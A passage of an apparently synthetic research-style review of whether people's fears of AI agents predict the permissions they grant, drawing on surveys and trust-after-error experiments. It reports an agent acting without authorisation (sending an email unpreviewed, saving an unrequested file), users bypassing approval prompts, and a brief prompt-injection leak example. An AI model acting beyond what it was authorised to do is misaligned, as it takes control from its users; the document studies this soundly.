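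The same survey can also support the calibration view. Many respondents would let an agent compare products, and some would let it fill a shopping cart. Comparing and choosing take most of the time, while paying takes a few seconds and can be hard to reverse. A shopper who delegates everything except the payment therefore keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the risk. In the earlier formula, B is tiny for the payment step, so even a small expected loss justifies doing it by hand.

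Respondents also had concerns that a spending limit doesn't address. They worried about errors, data security and losing control, and they were not confident that anyone would protect them if an agent made a mistake. If liability is the main obstacle, guaranteeing refunds should increase delegation even when the agent stays the same. Offering such a guarantee would be a good test of whether distrust or lack of usefulness is holding people back.

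### The mostly-talk view: people worry and carry on

On the mostly-talk view, people usually delegate to AI despite their fears. They answer surveys by thinking about AI in the abstract, where the dangers are easy to imagine, but when they decide whether to use it, they have a specific chore to do and an easy way to get rid of it.

The professional services firm EY draws on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries in *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, published with the 2026 results. Security is people's biggest fear, and two-thirds worry that AI systems will be hacked or breached. EY nevertheless concludes that such concerns are "not slowing adoption", since 16% of people had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months.

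According to EY, people get used to AI through small conveniences, such as planning a route or sorting out a customer service problem. They can easily check or override the results, so they become less hesitant and come to accept it. Each success makes it easier to hand over something more important, even if they still worry about hackers.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely than other developers to often approve actions without close review. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Knowing about the danger evidently hadn't made this group careful, though a survey taken at one time can't rule out that some would have been even less careful without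 that knowledge.

EY's headline figures are less persuasive support for the mostly-talk view. If two-thirds of people worry about hacking and 16% have let AI act for them, the users could all come from the third who don't worry, and fear could be keeping the rest away. A study has to show that worried people delegate as much as similar people who are not worried.

The survey also doesn't contradict Forrester's, because even in payments, three-quarters of people can be uncomfortable while a sizeable minority goes ahead. EY thinks people's concerns do affect how they want autonomy to work, including when they can intervene or opt out, so its position is close to the calibration view.

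### Which views can be true together

One person could fit all four views within a few months. Suppose a shop owner refuses for most of the spring to connect an agent to her inbox, even in a read-only mode that would save her an hour a day. She then connects it but insists on approving every reply. After two weeks she is clicking "approve" without reading the replies, but she still won't give the agent access to the shop's bank account. At any point that year, she would tell a survey company that she is very worried about hackers.

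Actual users also mix these responses. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave agents blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. They chose the limits carefully, then stopped paying attention to what the agents did within them. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied far more between developers than between kinds of delegated work, so an average could hide one group that is too cautious and another that hardly checks.

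The views conflict when they concern the same people, task and stage. For example, fear can't both keep shop owners from connecting their inboxes and have no effect on whether they do. The calibration and workaround views also give competing explanations of why experienced users auto-approve more. In February, Anthropic suggested that these users had learned to supervise better. In August, it said many users clicked through prompts reflexively and cited the widespread use of settings that bypass the prompts. Both explanations may be true of different users, but someone who turns off prompts to concentrate on the agent's work is much safer than someone who turns them off just to avoid being asked.

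### Five questions that separate the views

Since the same figure can often support two views, we need questions to which they give different answers.

| Question | Calibration | Workaround | Over-caution | Mostly talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does stated fear predict behaviour? | Yes, mainly where harm would be serious or irreversible | It predicts the limits people set, but not whether they keep to them | Yes, even where the possible loss is small | Hardly |
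| How fast does reliance recover after an error? | As fast as the agent's later record justifies | Quickly, and any extra checking soon fades | Slowly, even if the agent then performs well | Quickly, even if trust stays low |
| Do breaches leave lasting change? | Yes, in the practices that the breach showed to be unsafe | New rules last, but people stop following them | Yes, and people also give up safe uses | No, concern rises briefly and habits return |
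| Does fear improve checking? | Yes, for the riskiest actions | At first, until the number of requests wears people down | It mostly leaves less to check, because people delegate less | No |
| Do restrictions cause workarounds? | Rarely, if people can see the reason for them | Yes, and more as the burden grows | Rarely, because people do without the agent | Yes, whenever a restriction gets in the way |

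The question about stated fear arises because the over-caution and "mostly talk" views conflict. To answer it, a study has to record worry and behaviour in the same people and separate risky tasks from safe ones. A weak link between fear and delegation across all tasks could mean that fear has no effect, or that people sensibly ignore their fear when the task is safe, such as sorting newsletters.

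An agent's errors are useful to researchers because they give people a new reason to be afraid at a known moment. If an agent books a ride for the wrong hour and then makes 50 correct bookings, a calibrated user should be relying on it again. Someone who still refuses is overcautious, unless a mistake would now harm them much more. Researchers need to measure both reliance and trust, since the two may recover at different speeds.

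After a breach, a lasting response can be reasonable because the attacker may try again. Organisations also tend to respond with new rules. A year later, a study that counts the rules could find lasting change, while a study of what employees do could find almost none. The workaround view predicts this combination, so both measurements matter.

Measuring how carefully users check prompts distinguishes the calibration and workaround views best when researchers follow the users over time. Both views predict that a frightened user will read the first few prompts carefully, but they differ about the fiftieth. On the calibration view, the user should still catch a request to send money to a stranger, even if they have stopped reading requests to open files.

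The workaround and mostly-talk views both predict workarounds, so seeing them does little to show which view is right. The views differ on what happens when someone improves the restriction. If people work around it because it is a burden, they should comply once prompts are rare and easy to understand, as they did with the redesigned browser warnings. If they never took the danger seriously, a better prompt should make much less difference, and they'll keep looking for the setting that turns it off.

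## Do stated fears predict what people let agents do?

People's fear of AI agents only weakly predicts whether they will use one, but it better predicts which actions they will keep for themselves, especially payments. The evidence for both points is indirect, because researchers have mostly measured either what people say or what they do, and rarely both in the same people.

### What people say they would allow

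Forrester's respondents had little trust in AI shopping agents from any company, and three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent paying by itself. The few who would accept some autonomous payments would mostly accept them for routine or cheap purchases.

Consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan gave similar answers in a survey commissioned by Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. According to Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, 77% preferred a person to approve an agent's actions first, and one in ten was fully comfortable with an agent acting independently, including on financial decisions. But 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction. At least 30% of respondents preferred approval in general but didn't insist on it for every payment, even though payments are where they could lose the most. People may be stricter when answering a general question than when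 setting the actual rules.

EY asked people whether they would want AI to act by itself, assist them or stay uninvolved in ten everyday situations. While 36% would let AI redeem loyalty offers or discounts by itself, only 14% would let it make investment decisions. Risk seems to explain that difference, but not why only 15% wanted AI to find new food or personal care products by itself, since a bad choice there wastes little money. People probably enjoy choosing such products, or doubt that software knows their taste.

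In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, each participant judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, and rated how much of each task they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel averaged 2.40 and mental health 1.51. Personal finance fell between them at 2.07, although it tied with mental health for the highest privacy concern. People disagreed about finance. In 17% of answers they wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 18.7% they wanted it to do none.

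*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also tested which attitudes were associated with wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. The change for each extra point of privacy concern was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Among people who would pay something for a one-off automated service, each extra point of privacy concern was associated with offering about 8% more.

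Privacy concern added nothing to a prediction that already used trust and the other factors, but this leaves open whether fear of attackers affects delegation. The privacy questions covered companies sharing personal data and AI inferring sensitive information, neither of which requires an attacker. The analysis also compared people who trusted the agent equally, so it would miss any effect that worrying about data has on delegation by lowering trust.

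### Separating fear of attackers from other worries

Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reported that 82% of respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, worried about the accuracy and security of agents. Because this figure combines two fears, it could include both a programmer who expects buggy code and one who expects an attacker to steal passwords, though they have little reason to set the same limits on an agent.

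Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, and 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was. A year earlier, the figures were 56% and 57%. Meanwhile, the share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59%.

Falling fear may have led people to use agents, or using agents may have reduced their fear. But there is little reason to single out security, since concern about accuracy fell by almost as much and the share who saw cost as a barrier fell from 53% to 38%. Better and cheaper agents could explain the growth even if nobody's security fears had changed.

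Fear also seems to be a poor explanation for differences in use between occupations. Software architects were more sensitive than other groups to accuracy and security problems, yet 52% of them used agents every day, compared with 40% of developers. Architects may have more work that suits an agent. Within the main occupations, daily users were a little less worried than other people, so fear may still have some effect.

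General opinion polls are less useful here. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, in which 80% were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. Someone could hold either opinion without fearing prompt injection, and neither question is about granting permissions.

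The main surveys also differ in who answered and who had an interest in the results.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Who ran or paid for it | Does it isolate security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, Britain and Canada; no sample size in the public summary | April, apparently 2026 | Forrester, which sells market research | No, data security and privacy form one of four concerns |
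| Blackbox | 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | No date given | Sumsub, which sells identity checks | No |
| EY | 18,152 adults in 23 markets | 2026 edition | EY, which sells consulting | Yes, one question covers hacking and breaches |
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | 289 US adults who had used AI | April to July 2026 | University researchers | No, privacy only |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals | Late April 2026 | Stack Overflow | Partly, apart from accuracy and cost |

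The sponsors' interests matter most in findings about the remedies people say they want. Blackbox, which sells verification, found that 78% of respondents said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. EY asks directly about hacking but doesn't report whether people who worry about it delegate less than others.

### What people actually let agents do

Many developers who had not planned to use agents seem to have started using them. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the 2025 survey of 49,000 developers, about 31% used agents at least monthly, 17% planned to start, and around 38% had no plans to use them. Agent use then rose by 28 percentage points in less than a year. If the two surveys reached similar people, at least 11 points of that rise came from people who had not been planning to use agents, even if everyone who had planned to start did so.

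The two surveys may not have reached similar people. The 2026 sample was far smaller, and Our World in Data warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part, so they are not a random sample. But records of actual work suggest that much of the growth is real. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025. In the same report, which is based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the product.

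The best records of how much autonomy people give agents come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. People with around 750 sessions used full auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but this difference alone doesn't show that people start out afraid and gradually relax.

But the comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or disliked approving its actions, would have been less likely to get that far. The auto-approve rate could therefore rise with experience even if no individual became more willing to auto-approve. The study also didn't measure fear, so it can't show whether the people who kept approving each action were the worried ones.

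Anthropic also examined the actions of agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It could observe these actions through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. According to Darwin AI's summary of the results, *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% had some kind of safeguard. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering.

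These figures are reassuring about what agents were mostly doing in early 2026, but they are weaker evidence that people were holding agents back from dangerous work. Programming involves many small steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and few are irreversible however bold the programmer is. To detect caution, we would need to know how many irreversible actions people could have delegated but chose to do themselves.

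Anthropic also had to analyse each API action without seeing the longer sequence it belonged to, which is a serious limitation for prompt injection. Reading a bank statement to help with a budget is harmless, and so is opening a web page, but an agent that reads the statement and then opens a page whose address contains the account number has leaked that number.

One experiment let people choose between doing tasks themselves and delegating them to an AI assistant. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 undergraduates completed 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Of these students, 23 had no AI assistant, 25 could use one whenever they liked, and 25 were told to rely on one as much as possible.

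The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for risky operations, such as deleting a user, than for safe ones, such as looking up a role, but found no clear sign of this. Students averaged 0.39 exchanges with the assistant per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and the differences were not statistically significant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. Even in the group told to rely on the assistant, some students hardly used it.

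Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because students might have handled risky tasks by delegating more carefully instead of less often. The stakes were also low, because a student who deleted the wrong post in a test application lost nothing of their own. The differences between students are more informative, and they resemble what Wu and colleagues found among developers. Fear might explain some of these differences, but so might habit or a dislike of chatting with software, and the researchers didn't ask students about their reasons.

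### What organisations permit

Organisations have more to lose than most individuals and usually have someone responsible for security. They have still let agents do much more over the past year, mostly while keeping a person involved.

The workplace software company Notion, working with the investment firm Amplify Partners and the software company Vercel, collected 1,053 survey responses from people who build with AI between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Among those using agents, 10% gave them read-only access, 65% let them write data with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. A year earlier, only 52% of teams with agents had let them write data at all. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) adds that the share of all respondents with agents that could write data more than tripled, since many more teams now use agents.

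"Write data" could mean correcting a draft or changing a customer's account, and "human in the loop" could mean reviewing carefully or approving by reflex. What teams monitor gives some idea of their priorities. Asked to name up to three things they watched most closely once AI features were in use, 56% of respondents chose quality, 48% chose cost, and only 15% chose safety or policy.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their AI now acts on its own in cases that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. An organisation can belong to both this group and the 65% who keep a human in the loop. For example, it might stop requiring approval when an agent resets a password but still require it for payments.

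The same survey shows a more direct conflict between opinion and practice. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter listed defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen control. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define a new agent's limits, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He said organisations plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that restrict access between computer systems, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, the explanation fits the survey, since managers can sincerely fear agents and want strict limits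 but keep putting off the work of writing them.

Some leaders may also have a false sense of security. Although 84% of respondents said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. An organisation that can't see what its agents do will notice fewer reasons to worry, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Security teams are more consistent. In a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, 25% used agents for cyber defence, another 20% were running a closed pilot, and 20% had no plans to try them. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) quotes one respondent as saying that a "confidently wrong" agent is worse than a slow one. That is a fear of errors, which can be very damaging if an agent blocks legitimate traffic or dismisses a real alarm. Others mentioned data leaks,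 regulation and cost. So even among people who know a lot about attacks, low use of agents isn't evidence of how much they fear hijacking.

Security isn't always the top obstacle in surveys of business leaders. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, highlights integration with existing systems (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%) as challenges. Anthropic sells agents and Flashpoint sells information about threats, so they have reasons to emphasise different obstacles. Surveys that offer respondents all of these obstacles, including security, would give forecasters a better idea of how much security holds back adoption.

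### Why statements and behaviour differ

Much of the apparent contradiction between people's stated fears and what they let agents do comes from comparing different groups. In a July 2026 poll of Daily Tech Insider newsletter readers, 72.8% of respondents said an agent on their work computer should only offer suggestions, and only 3.5% would give it broad access with approval required for sensitive actions. These respondents were readers who chose to take part. The finding that 90% of agent-using teams let agents write data comes from Notion and its partners, who asked about permissions only among people who already used agents.

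Suppose 60 of 100 people are too worried to use an agent, and the other 40 use one and let it edit their files. A survey of all 100 would find that most people refuse to give agents access, while a survey of users would find that everyone grants it. The results differ even though everyone acted in line with their beliefs, because fear alone determined who uses an agent.

Consumer surveys can also leave out the people most deterred by fear. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recruited only people who had used AI, and 62% of them had a positive attitude towards it. Blackbox classed just 24 of its 1,050 respondents as sceptics. If fear keeps some people from using AI at all, both surveys will underestimate how much it reduces delegation.

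Even when the same person answers a survey and later uses an agent, they may use it for tasks very different from those they feared. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 responses, 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. When they developed software with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers depend on.

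A developer could be very afraid of agents and still use one all day. The fear might only limit what the developer lets the agent do on production systems, which a measure of daily use would miss. So forecasters can't infer from frequent use that fear doesn't matter, or from a worried survey response that someone refuses to use agents.

People also don't always choose their own limits. Stack Overflow found that half of senior executives used agents daily, and it says executive sponsorship helps drive workplace adoption. An employee whose manager expects them to use an agent may do so despite serious misgivings. Default settings also affect how much people delegate. When Anthropic made automated review the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August 2026, it initially left the feature optional for enterprise customers, which it said was to let administrators review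 the change. Two equally worried programmers could therefore have had agents with different levels of autonomy that month because one worked for a large company.

### Where statements and behaviour agree

Stated comfort and reported use match most closely for payments. About one in ten of Blackbox's respondents was fully comfortable with agents acting independently, even on financial decisions. In EY's survey, 10% of people said they had used an AI agent to buy products in the previous six months, and 11% said they had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. The surveys covered different populations, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but neither suggests that many people let agents handle their money while telling researchers they never would.

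The rest of EY's data is harder to interpret. The 16% who have used AI that acts on their behalf seem to include the 9% who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. At most five percentage points can be people who had only ridden in one, since 11% had delegated their finances and 11% had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases. Some respondents may also have been thinking of older kinds of automation, such as a regular grocery order or an app that moves spare money into savings.

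People also expect that they would take back financial tasks from an agent first. Blackbox asked what respondents would do if an agent made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% would stop using the agent entirely, while 55% would keep it for non-financial tasks and 31% would carry on as before. These are predictions about a hypothetical loss, and people who have actually lost money may react differently. But the answers suggest that people see delegation as a set of separate permissions, and that fear can lead them to withdraw one while keeping the others.

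Developers' wariness about letting agents change important systems also fits their reported use of AI in production. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Later in the year, Stack Overflow found that most developers said they didn't use AI in production systems.

This evidence favours the calibration view over the mostly-talk view for expensive or irreversible actions. It gives little support to the over-caution view of programming, where use has grown quickly. Payments are still open to both interpretations. When Forrester ran its survey, retailers and payment companies were still building agents that could complete a purchase, so many people who never let an agent pay may never have had the chance. A payment company could measure how much of the reluctance comes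 from fear by asking customers about specific worries before offering them an agent, then recording who lets it pay, for what, and up to what amount.

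## How reliance recovers after an automated system makes an error

People usually trust an automated system less after it makes an error, and they often rely on it less too. In most experiments, trust and reliance at least partly recover once the system works properly again. Recovery is slowest when people can't see that the system has improved, which is common among people who have stopped using an AI agent.

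### Research before AI agents

In an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one (design summarised in Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked. On trials 26 and 40 a pump responded inaccurately, and trust fell sharply.

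Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a pump had failed. In this model, trust carries over from one trial to the next, so a single fault can keep it low after the pump is working again. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials. It also links operators' use of automation to the combination of their trust and their confidence in their own manual control. Someone who distrusts a pump may still leave it on automatic if they expect to do worse by hand.

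In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated detector. They trusted the detector at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation increased reliance even when that reliance was unwarranted.

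Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name algorithm aversion to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as penalising a tool more harshly than a human adviser. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one explanation, that people expect automation to be perfect and so are surprised by any error.

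These results fit the over-caution view. But a single choice made soon after an error can't show how long the aversion lasts, so later researchers have measured trust repeatedly.

### Which errors cost the most trust

Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Its failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong.

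That last result is a problem for the calibration view because it means people judge a system partly by luck. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person. The user will probably lose less trust if the recipient deletes the file unread than if the recipient publishes it, even though the agent made the same mistake in both cases. People may therefore learn too little from near misses.

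People distinguish between serious and trivial errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators. Each participant saw 14 images with an AI system's classifications. Some saw no errors, while the rest saw the system flag one harmless image as dangerous. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

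Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 for a minor error in the same position. One participant said of the system, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The significant differences between groups were all in the military scenario, where people could imagine an error causing deaths. This supports the calibration view, although nobody in the experiment was harmed.

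Studies seem to disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, late errors did the most damage. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, and early errors did more damage than late ones. Trust fell after both but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Indiana University's project summary *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* also reports that early errors reduced confidence more.

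Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last image, so when the system erred on that image, participants saw no later correct answers that could have restored their trust. Kahr and colleagues followed people as they continued using the system, and suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

If early errors reduce reliance on agents more than later ones do, someone whose agent books the wrong flight in its first week may stop using it, while someone with hundreds of successful sessions keeps using it after the same mistake. Records of experienced users would then make people look more forgiving than they are.

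### How long the loss lasts

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which lost trust hardly recovered. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with the system's confidence as a percentage. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct. For the control group, the confidence figures were a reasonable guide throughout. For another group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but came with high confidence, and the 45 answers after them were as dependable as the control group's.

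The control group bet 7 cents on average, while the other group bet 5 cents. The researchers also varied the number of misleading answers. A single misleading answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. Participants who saw five misleading answers bet 5.4 cents on average up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, so their bets showed no sign of recovering.

Participants who had seen misleading answers recovered their judgement. After question 40, they were right about the system 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen no misleading answers. But they bet about 1.5 cents less per question. Since a correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, anyone who was right 90% of the time should generally have bet close to the maximum. Only 5 of the 60 answers were misleading, so the lower bets look like over-caution. This may not all be distrust of the AI, because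 participants were betting on their own verdicts, and the five confident errors may have made them doubt their own judgement.

The loss of trust also spread between subjects. When the system gave misleading answers only to maths questions or only to trivia questions, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected subject and 0.5 cents on the other. By analogy, if an agent makes errors in a spreadsheet, its user might also trust its emails less.

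*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, describes an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada in which people identified the dominant colour in images with the help of an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group, but that group's trust fell. Trust kept falling even after the aid had become 100% reliable, according to the university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab. In another group, reliability rose from 70% to 100% and trust rose with it.

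The participants received no feedback on their performance, so anyone who decided early that the aid was useless and stopped paying attention to it had no way of finding out that it had improved. Similarly, a person who abandoned a clumsy agent in 2025 doesn't see what its successors can do.

A follow-up suggests that reliance can improve when trust doesn't. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who did a similar task, and measured reliance by how often they changed their answer after the aid disagreed with them. Trust stayed roughly flat whether the aid was getting better or worse. Reliance tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

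These participants may not have noticed that the aid changed. A reliable aid disagrees with people mostly when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. The participants could therefore follow a better aid more often without forming any opinion of it. Either way, a survey of their trust would not have shown the change in their behavior.

Repeated failures make people less willing to delegate. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task the robot succeeded, then failed, then apologised with a sad face and asked for a second chance. After one failure, 90% of the students said they would give it another similar task, compared with 63% after two failures.

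The robot had failed half the time at both points, so the students weren't responding only to its failure rate. Their response can be reasonable, because two failures in four attempts are stronger evidence of an unreliable robot than one in two, which could be bad luck. The number of students still willing to continue is more surprising. But they were answering a question about a robot carrying foam bricks, and might have been stricter with an agent that had access to their bank account.

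### Do people overreact to errors?

A fall in reliance is excessive only if it is larger than the system's record justifies. Anthis and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of the two. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool that turned written prompts into diagrams. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned $0.50 each time it produced a correct one.

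For each new diagram, the software drew a random price. If the participant's bid was at least as high as the price, they paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what using the tool is worth, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good price. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, using the tool is worth $0.50 multiplied by the chance of success.

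| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate shown | Expected payoff | Average bid | Bid as share of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

Between one error and five, the expected payoff fell by $0.20 but the average bid fell by only $0.06, so participants seem to have reacted too little to the extra errors. In every group, they also bid less than the tool appeared to be worth, and the gap was widest for the best tool. Simple algorithm aversion doesn't explain this well, since people who overreact to errors should have bid much less after five errors than after one.

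The comparison assumes that participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the ten attempts. Ten attempts are a small sample, and a sensible person would also consider their earlier experience with AI. If participants gave that experience the same weight as about 23 more attempts, a fall of $0.06 would be right. So the small fall doesn't prove that they ignored the errors.

Participants also had to write their own prompts, so anyone who doubted they could write a good one, disliked the effort or disliked gambling had a reason to bid low however good the tool was. Participants did not see the results of their prompts until the end, so the experiment shows how people respond to a known record of errors, but not how their reliance recovers.

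Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off more than errors on hard ones to a statistically significant degree, though Anthis and colleagues had expected them to. The average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones. An agent that handles a complicated contract but gets a simple date wrong may therefore lose less goodwill than its designers fear.

Participants watched these errors happen to a hypothetical user and lost nothing themselves. At work, an AI error can also damage the reputation of the person who passes it on. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people received advice from an expert with an AI assistant, and errors lowered their opinion of the expert's knowledge. An employee who stops delegating client reports after a bad one may be protecting their reputation, which a 50-cent reward doesn't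 capture.

### Wrong results and unapproved actions

An agent can upset its user without producing a wrong answer. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. They rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

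| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but students worried about the email, which OpenClaw sent without showing them a preview. All 20 students raised this in their comments, though most thought the email was adequate or good. With the assignment, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting. The researchers call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well.

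There is some evidence that regret follows unapproved action more than poor output, but it isn't conclusive. The email received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the fall in trust. The email task also differed from the others because an email can't be recalled and another person, in this case a professor, sees it.

Sending the email wasn't clearly overreach either, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. A clearer case of overreach came in the planning task, when OpenClaw saved a schedule as a file without telling the students, and eight of them were surprised to find it. Trust in that task was still close to the average for the other tasks without an email. People may forgive overreach when it is harmless and easy to reverse, as the calibration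 view predicts.

If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust rose from 3.10 after the email to 3.95 on the next task. In the betting game, by contrast, distrust spread from one subject to another. A confidently wrong answer casts doubt on a system's overall competence, whereas an unreviewed email mostly shows that the agent shouldn't send emails unsupervised. None of the students ruled out using OpenClaw again, although nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. They used a test email account and made-up documents, so a mistake with a real professor might have lowered their trust for longer.

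### What speeds recovery

*When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) reviews 62 studies and divides the process into four stages: something goes wrong, the user tries to understand it, the system or its provider responds, and the user settles on a new level of trust. Explanations can help with the second stage, since a user who knows why an error happened can judge whether it will happen again.

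Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested how an explanation affects trust in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, a robot teammate refused a request for help. It told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. It became available again 30 seconds later. Trust dropped by a similar amount in both groups, but by the end it had recovered much further among players who had received the explanation.

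| Experiment | What followed the failure | Trust lost | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Later help, no explanation | 3.85 points out of 10 | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues | Later help and an explanation | 3.21 points out of 10 | 98% |
| Naderi and colleagues, fetching bricks | An apology | 19.5 points out of 100 | 44% |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting bricks | An apology | 20.1 points out of 100 | 38% |

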